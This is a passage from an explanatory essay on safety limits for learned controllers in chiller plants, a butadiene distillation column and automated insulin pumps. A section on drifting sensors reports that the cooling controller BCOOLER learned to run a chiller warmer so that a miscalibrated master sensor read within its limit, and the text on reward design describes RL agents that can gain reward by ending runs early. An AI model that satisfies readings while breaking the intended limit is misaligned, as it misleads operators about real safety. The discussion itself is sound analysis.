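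BCOOLER applies the action constraints in ordinary code before the networks see a candidate action, so enforcement depends on that code and the list it works from being correct, not on the networks. Outside BCOOLER, the building management system runs its own safety checks and can alter a command before it reaches the equipment.

Trane's controller was also the fallback. It ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Trane's controller took back control automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

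### Savings and violations

Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER and Trane's controller daily for about three months at each site. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved more in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment has spare capacity and the controller has more options.

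This is much better evidence than a comparison with past years. Trane had also tuned its controller before the test, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the researchers worked for the companies that built the system, and they tested it at only two sites. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats the trial as the field evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

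The evidence on safety is weaker. BCOOLER met the outcome constraints most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some of the violations by both controllers occurred because some limits were tighter than necessary, so a recorded violation may not indicate a real problem.

The trial was too short to show how often rare accidents would happen. Because the controllers alternated, BCOOLER ran the two plants for only about 90 days in total. Even if nothing had gone seriously wrong in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one serious event a month (at the usual 95% confidence level). A longer trial would have narrowed this down, but a plant that cools flats and a clinic needs its limits to work from the first day.

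### Writing the constraints down

The constraints were harder to obtain than the algorithm that applied them. Facility managers can recognize when something is wrong, but nobody had asked these managers for a complete list of rules in mathematical form. Luo and colleagues drew up the list with them and with Trane before the trial, and had to keep correcting it afterwards.

Some of the rules were complicated. One outcome constraint on a temperature t₁ had the form

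t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (o₁ − l₂)(h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂)))).

The other symbols stand for measurements and for values the manager had chosen, some of which could change over time. The formula sets a ceiling on the water temperature that changes with conditions. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants the ceiling to fall from 50 °F on a 60-degree day to 42 °F on a 90-degree day, with 3 degrees of slack and a cap of 50 °F. On a 75-degree day, the ceiling is 46 °F plus the 3 degrees of slack, so the water has to stay at or below 49 °F. An experienced manager might apply a rule like this for years without writing it down.

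Chillers wear out if they switch on and off too often, so one rule allowed a change only once every two hours. Before switching a chiller off, the program would have had to predict whether the rest could provide enough cooling for two hours, whereas its other decisions needed a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues took this decision away from the networks and wrote fixed rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, for how many chillers to run. The networks chose the remaining settings. The researchers also kept BCOOLER from controlling the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects of that order unfold over weeks.

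The constraints and useful commands differed between refrigeration and free cooling. To handle this, BCOOLER always produced the full set of commands, and the plant ignored those that did not apply to the current mode.

### When no command is permitted

Several times BCOOLER produced no command because its constraints conflicted and eliminated every candidate. This can easily happen even when each rule is sensible. Suppose the load has dropped, and a rule for low loads allows only one condenser pump. Another rule caps the flow through one pump at 2,000 gallons a minute. A third requires at least 2,400 gallons a minute while two chillers are running. A fourth prevents the second chiller from stopping yet because it started an hour ago, so no command can satisfy all four rules.

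BCOOLER then handed control back to Trane's controller, which had run the plant for years under less explicit rules. This is a good outcome if the old controller can handle the situation. A machine without a trusted fallback would have to break one of its constraints or stop, and its designers would need to decide in advance which it should do.

The engineers traced each conflict to the constraints that caused it and worked out with Trane which of those constraints the plant needed. They also compared BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had done something that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it, so the engineers relaxed those constraints. The old controller's past use of a command is reasonable evidence that the command is harmless, at least under the same conditions.

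Both methods find constraints that are too strict but not ones that are missing, because the program runs normally when a constraint is missing. The list would tend to become more permissive over time, as staff loosened rules that got in the way and had no equally reliable signal for rules they had forgotten.

### Drifting sensors

The sensors were also a weak point, as at Buncefield. Before training, the team found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped, or gave physically impossible readings, and some whose units differed from those in the constraints. Automatic checks caught many such faults during operation, but staff found others only when they watched BCOOLER closely or when it lost control of the plant.

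Temperature sensors also drifted slowly out of calibration. At one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor on the common pipe, although the two measured nearly the same water. The outcome constraint limited the master sensor's reading to at most 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which made the master sensor read 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the program corrected for a faulty sensor and saved energy. They are right if the master sensor was accurate. If it was reading 2 degrees low, the water was really at 47 °F, and BCOOLER was breaking the intended limit even though every reading on the screen was within it. The action constraint would not have helped, since 47 is well inside the permitted range of 40 to 52. A program that minimises energy use tends to run close to its limits, so it leaves less room for sensor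 error than a cautious operator would.

### Operators' trust and the reported savings

Similar systems have since spread, though slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that a learned program had controlled the airflow in one of its data centre regions since 2021, cutting fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The program adjusts a single setpoint, while the permitted ranges stay fixed at 18 to 30 °C and 13 to 80% humidity. Meta trained it in a simulator because learning on the live system might overheat the servers. At the time of the report, Meta was extending it to other existing sites. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre cut costs by 11 to 15% with reinforcement learning, according to Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies and studies data centres.

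Other operators can't easily tell what savings to expect from these figures, because some measure cooling energy and others fan energy or cost, each against a different baseline. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to an operator's own site. It notes that the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 40% from 2016. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to energy saved, and that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

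Most operators remain unwilling to hand over control, even within limits. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked what operators would let a properly trained AI system decide:

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
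| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the uses listed | 6% | 9% |

The question did not specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. Operators also have few public case studies to consult, because companies with successful projects often keep the results private.

Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists more specific objections, including loss of control, opaque decisions, and uncertainty about who is accountable for them. Limiting the setpoint to a range only partly addresses the loss of control. The vendor Vigilent claims that its cooling software has not caused an outage since 2008, and credits safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem. Full cooling is a sensible safe state because it keeps the servers cold, though it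 wastes energy for a while.

Smolaks expects operators to prefer advisory software in the short term, although it saves less than direct control. Google started with advisory software too, and its operators found that following the advice was too much work.

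## A chemical distillation column controlled by reinforcement learning

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a program trained by reinforcement learning has controlled two valves on a distillation column since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a gas that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, turns into rubber. Because the hydrocarbons in the column can catch fire, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the program, kept the plant's existing protection in place and gave the program control in stages.

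### Two valves every 15 minutes

A distillation column separates substances by boiling point. Heat turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises, while the substance with the higher boiling point collects as liquid at the bottom. In this column the two substances boil at nearly the same temperature, so small changes in heat or liquid level can spoil the product.

The column gets its heat from boiler steam, which costs money, and from waste heat elsewhere in the plant, which is free but unsteady. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, quotes a Yokogawa manager as saying that waste heat could push the product out of specification, while using ordinary energy gave up the saving. Rain, snow and changes in the raw material make the two heat sources harder to balance.

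Most plants use PID control for such work, which moves a valve according to how far a measurement is from its setpoint, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that picks the setpoints. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, and advanced process control works poorly when the raw material changes a lot. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they tried and failed to automate the two valves by conventional means.

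Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account of a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

### How the program learned

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually chooses the commands that bring higher rewards more often. Trial and error on a real column would waste product and might cause an accident, so the program learned on a simulator.

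Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) is named after the methods it uses to keep the number of trials down. Ten valves with ten positions each have 10 billion combinations, but a factorial method learns about each valve separately, which leaves 100 options. Kernel functions estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones the program has already met. Dynamic policy programming keeps each revision of the controller close to the last, so one misleading trial can't undo much of what the program has learned. FKDPP needed about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president.

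Yokogawa had tested FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) then applied reinforcement learning to a large chemical process in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, and called this work a first step towards real plants.

The reward doesn't work as a hard limit. Suppose the program loses one point for each percentage point by which the liquid level misses its target, and two points for each tonne of steam it uses. If it can save three tonnes by letting the level drift five percentage points, it gains six points and loses five, so it lets the level drift. A harsher penalty would make this rarer, but the program would still learn about the penalty only from situations the simulator produced. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls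 hard constraints a major remaining challenge in process control. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), a review, also stresses the need to build in safety constraints.

The companies' accounts differ on what went into the simulator. Yokogawa's 2022 press release mentions the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions data from the plant itself. Design documents describe the column before years of wear and dirt. Operating data describe the real column, but mostly under settings that operators chose. The BCOOLER team had found that a program learns little from such data about commands that nobody tries.

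### From simulation to direct control

Engineers first used the plant's past records to check whether the trained program's control was stable and how it responded to problems. This test is limited because the records show what happened after the operator's command, not what would have happened after the program's. The engineers also gave the program live readings and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or the energy saving unclear, they went back to training.

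For about the next six months, operators reviewed the program's proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the computer system that runs the plant. If they reviewed one proposal every 15 minutes around the clock, they reviewed about 17,500 in total.

| Stage | Who moves the real valves | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Poor control in the conditions simulated |
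| Engineering review | Operators, as before | Proposals that look wrong to an expert |
| Human approval | Operators, using proposals they accept | Effects of the accepted proposals on the real column |
| Direct control | The program, within limits | Effects of all its permitted commands |

Google dropped human approval to save work, but at Yokkaichi human approval was a planned test. Sakura says the long review reduced the risk and helped operators trust the program. The company accounts do not report how many proposals the operators rejected, so it is unclear how many mistakes they caught.

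Requiring approval also means that when an operator rejects an odd proposal, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed the column or saved steam. Under direct control, the program can carry out the same command if it is within the limits.

During the first 35 days of direct control, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say that operators have since become comfortable with it, and that people can learn new techniques by watching it.

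The calls suggest that switching the program off took longer in practice than in theory, because some operators asked permission first. Everyone also had a reason to wait. According to Chemical Processing, the trial would succeed only if the program ran the column alone for at least 30 days, so switching it off as a precaution would have put that result at risk.

### Which layer stops which fault

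The program changes the valve openings directly, whereas most of BCOOLER's commands were setpoints. A limit on a valve opening is easy to enforce, but it constrains the outcome that matters, such as the liquid level, less directly than a limit on a setpoint does.

Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, explain in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that FKDPP runs on a separate computer linked to the distributed control system. The separation is useful only if the control system enforces the limits, so that they still hold when the AI computer has a fault. Control Global mentions "rule-based limits" but doesn't give their values or say which computer enforces them.

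The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and Yokogawa says that the control system can also work with separate emergency shutdown devices. Before direct control began, the plant's technical team checked that the program interacted correctly with the alarm and safety systems. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Layers of this kind normally divide the work as follows:

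| Fault | Layer that should respond | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Program requests a valve opening outside the permitted range | Rule-based limit | A correct range, enforced outside the program |
| Program freezes or loses its connection | Planned response to an AI malfunction | Prompt detection that commands have stopped |
| Permitted valve openings let the level drift | Alarm, then an operator who switches the AI off | A working level sensor and enough time |
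| Level or pressure becomes dangerous | Interlock or safety instrumented system | A sensor that still works |
| Product quality falls while the level stays normal | Quality measurement, then an operator | Frequent, accurate measurements |

In a made-up example, the target liquid level is 50%, an alarm sounds at 65% and an automatic shutdown starts at 80%. The limits allow the heating valve to be 20% to 80% open. When sudden cold rain cuts the waste heat, the valve should open to 60%, but the program leaves it at 35%. Too little liquid boils, so the level rises by one percentage point a minute.

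The limit has no effect, because 35% is a permitted opening. The alarm sounds after 15 minutes, and the operator has another 15 to switch the program off and open the valve before the shutdown acts. If the program had commanded an opening of 5%, the limit would have held the valve at 20%. The level would still have risen, but more slowly than at 5%.

If the level sensor sticks at 52%, neither the program nor the alarm detects a rise in the level, and only a shutdown with its own sensor acts. Plant staff say the program keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%. That band measures how well the program controls the column and isn't a hard limit.

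### Going back to manual control

BCOOLER handed control back to an older automatic controller when it ran into problems. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never controlled these two valves, so switching the AI off returns control of them to the operators. Plant staff can also go back to an earlier version of the program if a new one performs poorly, but this doesn't fix a fault that both versions share.

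The fallback therefore depends on people who still know how to run the column. Yokogawa's 2022 release cites the ageing of experienced staff and the lack of replacements as a reason for adopting such technology. Operators who seldom adjust the valves may also lose the skill. In METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial safety projects that the Japanese government subsidised, the power company Kansai Electric says it relies on veterans to deal with accidents at its power stations and fears that their expertise will decline as automation takes over routine work.

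Regular practice at manual control would preserve the skill, at the cost of some steam.

### The reported results

The first period of direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report no manual takeover and no product outside its specification during those 35 days (840 hours). The run ended because the plant was due to shut down for annual maintenance.

The clean record may not have been unusual for this plant. Chemical Processing reports that the plant already met its specification except during occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the trial equalled that of average periods of normal operation. If upsets had happened at random under manual control, once every two months on average, the chance of a 35-day run without one would have been about 56%.

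The program went back into service after maintenance and ran for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept the column stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year, and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. By 2026, according to Sakura, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

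Yokogawa's releases and Chemical Processing's article come from the companies involved, and Control Global says it produced its 2026 account with Yokogawa's support. The companies know the plant best but have an interest in its success.

The steam figure also needs care because its baseline is unclear. According to a note in Yokogawa's 2023 release, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, but Donepudi and colleagues describe a 40% cut in the steam consumption of the whole column. If holding the level took half of the column's steam, a 40% cut in that half would save 20% overall. The companies also compare the program with earlier manual operation. This is weaker evidence than the BCOOLER trial, which alternated controllers daily, because changes in weather, raw material or the supply of waste heat could explain part of the difference.

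METI's casebook predicted a saving of about 70 person-days a year. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that is about one minute per adjustment, so operators may benefit mainly from fewer interruptions.

The sources also disagree about whether the controller stayed the same. The 2023 release says the same control model could stay in use after the maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Staff were also building a further version. If the program changed substantially, the four-year record is evidence more about a series of controllers and the engineers who revised them than about any one version.

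### What uneventful running can prove

If serious events happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a time T is

P(no events) = e^(−λT).

If serious events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a period T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A period T without an event therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above 3/T. That limit is one event every 12 days after 35 days without one, and one every 16 months after four years. Showing this way that such events happen less than once a century would take 300 years of operation without one.

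Rather than wait that long, engineers multiply estimates of how often each layer fails. They can't get these estimates from four years without an incident, because the plant could have stayed safe for different reasons. The program may never have sent a dangerous command, or it may have sent them often and the limits blocked every one. Operators may also have fixed problems before any limit was needed.

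Control Global's account doesn't give the number of times each limit acted, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. If a limit had to act 300 times and worked every time, its failure probability is probably below 1%, by the same calculation (3 ÷ 300). If it never had to act, the four years provide no evidence about whether it works.

Running without incident shows that the program can handle the ordinary variation of a real column, including hot summers and cold winters, and that the limits leave the program enough freedom to do its job. Both are achievements, since conventional control had failed here.

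Experience at other plants could add to the record. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a podcast about FKDPP, lists uses in heat and steam management and in food fermentation. METI's casebook also describes a separate project in which the oil company ENEOS Corporation set out to automate whole refinery and petrochemical units. But each site has its own equipment and limits, so a good record in a fermentation tank would be weak evidence that an interlock on a butadiene column works.

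Engineers can test the limits directly. During a maintenance shutdown, they could have the AI computer request a forbidden valve opening and check that the valve stays within its limit. They could also disconnect the computer, or feed a false high-level reading to the shutdown system, and see what happens. A few hours of such tests would reveal more about the limits than years of operation in which nothing reached them.

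## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

An automated insulin delivery system measures a person's blood sugar (glucose) and sets their insulin dose without human approval. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness and, in severe cases, kill them within hours. Too little causes glucose to rise, and dangerous amounts of acid can build up in the blood within hours, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis.

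The distillation column at Yokkaichi could shut down if everything else failed. But a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin around the clock, so a pump that stops also puts its user at risk. This makes it hard to decide what the pump should do when something goes wrong.

### The loop and its delays

A sensor measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin, typically every five minutes. A program calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The pump can give a slow, steady flow, called the basal rate, or a larger single dose, called a bolus. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). They judge these systems largely by time in range, the share of the day a patient spends between those values.

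The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two delays that make this difficult. Glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood, and rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its peak. By the time a dose has its strongest effect, the program has made another 12 to 24 decisions. The pump also can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so it can only stop adding more. If that isn't enough, the person has to eat or drink something sugary.

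Some programs use PID control, the method that most chemical plants use for their valves. Others use model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model to predict the effects of different doses and picks the best, much as BCOOLER did for chillers. Neither method requires machine learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient used both methods. Glucose was in range 74.4% of the time with model predictive control and 63.7% with PID, with no significant difference in time below 70.

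The American manufacturer Tandem uses a program called Control-IQ+ that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. The program adjusts the insulin flow every five minutes and can give a correction bolus on its own. Nobody approves these 288 daily adjustments, many of which happen while the user is asleep. Most commercial systems are still hybrids, meaning the user has to tell the program about meals.

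### Five limits in a public design

OpenAPS is a free design for an automated insulin-dosing system that people with diabetes have published and improved since 2015. Anyone can read its safety limits and code, so it is a good example of how such limits fit together.

OpenAPS normally works by temporarily changing the basal rate. Suppose a user's preset rate is 1 unit an hour now and 1.2 units an hour at its highest point in the day. OpenAPS allows at most four times the current rate (4 units an hour), three times the day's highest rate (3.6), or the maximum stored in the pump, whichever is lowest. If the pump's maximum is 3.5, the limit is 3.5. The pump enforces its own maximum, so that maximum holds even if OpenAPS has a fault. The two multiples offer weaker protection because they are part of the program.

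The original design sent no boluses. A later version can give small ones, by default no larger than 30 minutes' worth of the preset flow, which is half a unit for this user. Limiting the size of each dose doesn't prevent a large total, because six half-unit doses in 25 minutes add up to 3 units.

OpenAPS therefore also caps active insulin, the insulin that the body has received but not yet used. The program estimates it from past doses:

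active insulin = d₁φ(t₁) + d₂φ(t₂) + …

Here d₁ is the size of a dose, t₁ is the time since the pump gave it, and φ is a curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the insulin wears off. If φ fell in a straight line over four hours, 2 units from two hours ago would count as 1 unit. With a cap of 3 units, the program could then add up to 2 more. The running total doesn't reset on the hour, so it avoids the loophole of a limit that does. The user chooses the cap in advance. It is zero by default, so the program can reduce the preset flow but can't add to it until the user raises the cap.

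The program stops the insulin flow when glucose is low or predicted to be low soon. This limit depends on the state of the body, so it relies on the sensor.

The last limit covers missing data. Every temporary rate expires, normally after 30 minutes, and the pump then returns to the preset rate on its own. If the program crashes just after setting the rate to 3.5 units an hour, which is 2.5 above the preset rate, the pump delivers an extra 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units before it reverts. The designers can calculate this worst case without knowing why the program crashed.

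| Limit | What it relies on | When it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum basal rate | The command | A permitted rate continues for too long |
| Maximum single dose | The command | Many small doses add up |
| Cap on active insulin | A correct record of doses and how fast they wear off | The insulin never arrived, or the user injected more by hand |
| Suspension at low glucose | The sensor and the prediction | The sensor reads too high |
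| Return to the preset rate | A clock in the pump | The preset rate is wrong for that day |

### When the sensor reads 250

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the cap on active insulin is 3 units, and no extra insulin is active yet. The sensor reads 250 and the target is 100, so the program calculates a dose of

(250 − 100) ÷ 50 = 3 units,

which the cap allows. If glucose really is 250, it falls to about 100 and the cap has done no harm. If it is really 120, the same 3 units would lower it by 150, to an impossible −30. In practice the body releases some sugar of its own, but the person is heading for a severe low.

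To keep glucose g at or above 70, the active insulin can be at most (g − 70) ÷ 50 units. That is 3.6 units at a true glucose of 250 and only 1 unit at 120. A cap of 1 unit would prevent a low in both cases, but it would bring someone at 250 down only to 200. Any single cap is therefore too loose at 120 or too tight at 250, and with a bad sensor the same person could be in either case on the same afternoon.

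The other limits help only partly. At 3.5 units an hour, the pump needs at least 72 minutes to deliver 3 units more than the preset flow. If the sensor recovers in that time, the program can stop early. If it doesn't, the program never suspends the flow, because the false reading stays far above 70. Even if the sensor recovers just after the pump delivers the last of the 3 extra units, suspending the flow withholds only 1 unit an hour, so making up for the excess would take three hours. A finger-prick blood test protects much better because it doesn't use the sensor.

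### The FDA's controls

The FDA regulates the sensor, the pump and the dosing program separately, so that users can combine products from different companies. In 2019 it authorised Control-IQ, the forerunner of Control-IQ+, and created a class for dosing programs, which it calls interoperable automated glycemic controllers. Manufacturers have to meet special controls, which are requirements specific to that class.

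These require clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use the program, and a study showing that users can operate it safely. The manufacturer must specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to work with it. The manufacturer must also trace every hazard it identifies to a safeguard and show that the safeguard works in the final design. If the link between the devices fails, the system must keep treatment safe during the interruption and after the link returns. The program must also log critical events.

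The rule doesn't set a maximum dose. A single number would be hard to choose because a small child and a large adult may need very different amounts of insulin. The manufacturer chooses the limits and has to persuade the FDA that the whole system is safe.

The rule for sensors does set numerical limits. In the manufacturer's clinical study, more than 99% of readings above 180 must be within 40% of a blood measurement, and no reading may be above 180 when the blood measurement is below 70. A reading of 250 at a true value of 120 is off by 108%, so an approved sensor could produce it, but only rarely. These percentages count each reading separately, but the danger depends on how long an error lasts. One wrong reading leads to five minutes of wrong flow, while a faulty sensor can be wrong all night.

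### Trials of commercial systems

The evidence that automated systems improve glucose control is much stronger than the evidence for hospital dose limits. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues analysed 28 randomised trials in people with type 1 diabetes. Every commercial system in the analysis reduced the time patients spent below range, and Medtronic's MiniMed 780G had the highest time in range, ahead of Control-IQ. Rates of severe low glucose and of ketoacidosis were similar.

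Tandem Diabetes Care summarises two further trials of its own system in a press release. In one, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes who used Control-IQ spent about three more hours a day in the target glucose range for pregnancy than women on their usual treatment. The other included more than 300 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to its own insulin. A1C, a measure of average blood glucose over roughly three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with Control-IQ+ and by 0.3 with existing treatment.

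The company adds that nobody in the second trial developed ketoacidosis. This is reassuring, but even if all 300 patients had used the pump, a true rate of 1 in 100 over the length of the trial could still have produced no cases, by the same calculation as for the column at Yokkaichi.

These trials test the sensor, program, pump and limits together. They show that the combination works well for most people when the devices work properly. They can't show how much each limit contributes, and they include too few devices to reveal a manufacturing fault in one batch.

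### A neural network against a conventional program

Learned controllers have been tested in patients, but only in small studies. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot crossover trial in which patients used both a neural network and an established program based on model predictive control.

| | Neural network | Established program |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.5% |
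| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The network needed one-sixth of the computation, which could matter in a small battery-powered device. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues conclude that machine learning may at first reduce the computation that proven methods need rather than replace those methods. The similar results are encouraging, but a pilot is too small to compare rare accidents. A network that matches an established program on ordinary days may also behave differently on a day unlike any in its training data.

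### Reinforcement learning with a safety layer

Trial and error on real people would be dangerous, so researchers train reinforcement learning programs on virtual patients, which are sets of equations that model how the body handles food and insulin.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that if a dosing program is trained with only negative rewards, it can raise its total reward by ending the run early. In their simulator, a run ends early when the treatment fails, so such rewards could favour doses that put the patient in an emergency. They kept all rewards between 0 and 1 to avoid this.

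Many researchers score glucose with a risk index. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, give the formula as

risk(g) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381))².

The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both ends of the target range. It rises much faster below the range than above it. A glucose of 54 scores about 18.5, the same as 232, because a severe low is a more immediate danger. But this kind of score only discourages bad outcomes, so both teams added a separate safety mechanism.

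Zhao and colleagues also noticed that hard limits can make the smallest and largest permitted doses more likely than they should be. Programs like theirs normally draw a dose from a bell curve, which has no ends, and the software then moves any draw outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The team instead used a curve that stays within the range. A safety module then checks the current glucose and its trend and adjusts the dose if necessary. Glucose was in the target range for a median of 87.45% of the time, and no virtual patient had a severe low.

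Huang and colleagues object that correcting a dose based on current glucose comes too late to prevent a problem. Their safety limiter instead uses a learned model to predict glucose after each candidate dose, and it rejects any sequence of doses predicted to take glucose below 54. It then chooses the remaining sequence with the highest reward. If it rejects every sequence, a simpler safety controller chooses the dose. In simulated adult patients, glucose was in range 72.51% of the time, 2.54% more than with the baseline program, with no increase in severe highs or lows.

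The hard limit on the dose itself does very little in this design. The program produces a number a from −1 to 1, which the software converts into a flow of

5 × e^(4(a − 1)) units a minute.

At a = 0, the middle of the scale, the pump gives about 0.09 units a minute. At a = 1 it gives 5 units a minute, enough in one minute to lower the example patient's glucose by 250 mg/dL. Protection against an overdose therefore depends mostly on the predictions. A model that overestimates future glucose would allow a dangerous dose, as BCOOLER's networks could allow water that was too warm.

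The two results don't show which design is better, because the teams ran different tests. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, by Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), avoids dangerous experiments in another way, by training on patients' existing glucose and insulin records. Like the old controller's data at BCOOLER's sites, these records contain little information about commands that nobody tried.

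### Every dose within bounds

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much a pure dose limit can do. Its program predicts glucose with several neural networks and searches for the best sequence of doses. A safety layer then replaces any dose that breaks a range or rate limit with the nearest permitted dose. This layer uses a fixed rule with no learned parts and records every change.

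In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the safety layer changed every dose the program proposed, by an average of 1.665 units per five-minute step. The published accounts of Google's cooling system and the Yokkaichi column don't include this kind of count. Zhang and colleagues say that the limits may have been too strict, the program too aggressive, or both. Either way, the limits were helping to set every dose instead of only correcting rare mistakes.

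On average the ten virtual patients did fairly well, with 77.6% of their time in range and 3.8% below it. But the fifth of cases with the most low glucose spent 11.0% of their time below 70, or more than two and a half hours a day. Small disturbances made this much worse:

| Condition | Average time in range | Time below range, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.6% | 11.0% |
| Random error in the sensor | 77.6% | 30.5% |
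| Random error in the doses | 72.6% | 24.0% |
| Doses five minutes late | 72.7% | 34.0% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 37.4% |

Sensor error didn't change the average time in range, but it nearly tripled the worst-off patients' time below range. With 5% of readings missing, about 14 a day, the worst-off patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for nearly nine hours a day, even though the safety layer kept every dose within its bounds.

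Zhang and colleagues also ran three standard reinforcement learning programs behind the same safety layer. One of them left its patients below range for 34.7% of the time, about nine times as long as the main program did. Another kept its patients in range for only 23.9% of the time. The same hard limits therefore allowed both fairly good and terrible treatment, depending on the program.

One reason is that all the virtual patients had the same limits. Adolescents were about twice as sensitive to insulin as the patients with stable glucose, so the same permitted dose lowered their glucose further. Zhang and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for sensitive patients. They also tried using reinforcement learning to suggest doses to the main program. Average time in range fell slightly, from 77.5% to 76%, but time below range for the worst fifth of patients fell from 11.0% to 6.7%. That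 seems a good trade, because the device can kill the patients it treats worst. These results come only from virtual patients, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the system is safe for real ones.

### Sensors that read falsely low

In real use, the largest recent failures have mostly led to too little insulin. In November 2025 the American company Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give false low readings. Mugglehead, a business news site, reports nearly three million affected sensors, seven deaths and more than 700 injuries worldwide. Abbott described the cases as potentially associated with the fault, so the fault may not have caused all of them. Many people with these sensors inject their insulin by hand, and the totals don't show how many of those harmed had an automated pump.

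If the sensor for an automated pump reads 65 mg/dL when the person's glucose is really 220, the program suspends insulin. Dose limits don't prevent this, because a flow of zero is within all of them. If the preset rate of 1 unit an hour was just enough to keep glucose steady, each hour without it eventually adds about 50 mg/dL. The person may raise their glucose further by eating sugar to treat a low that isn't there.

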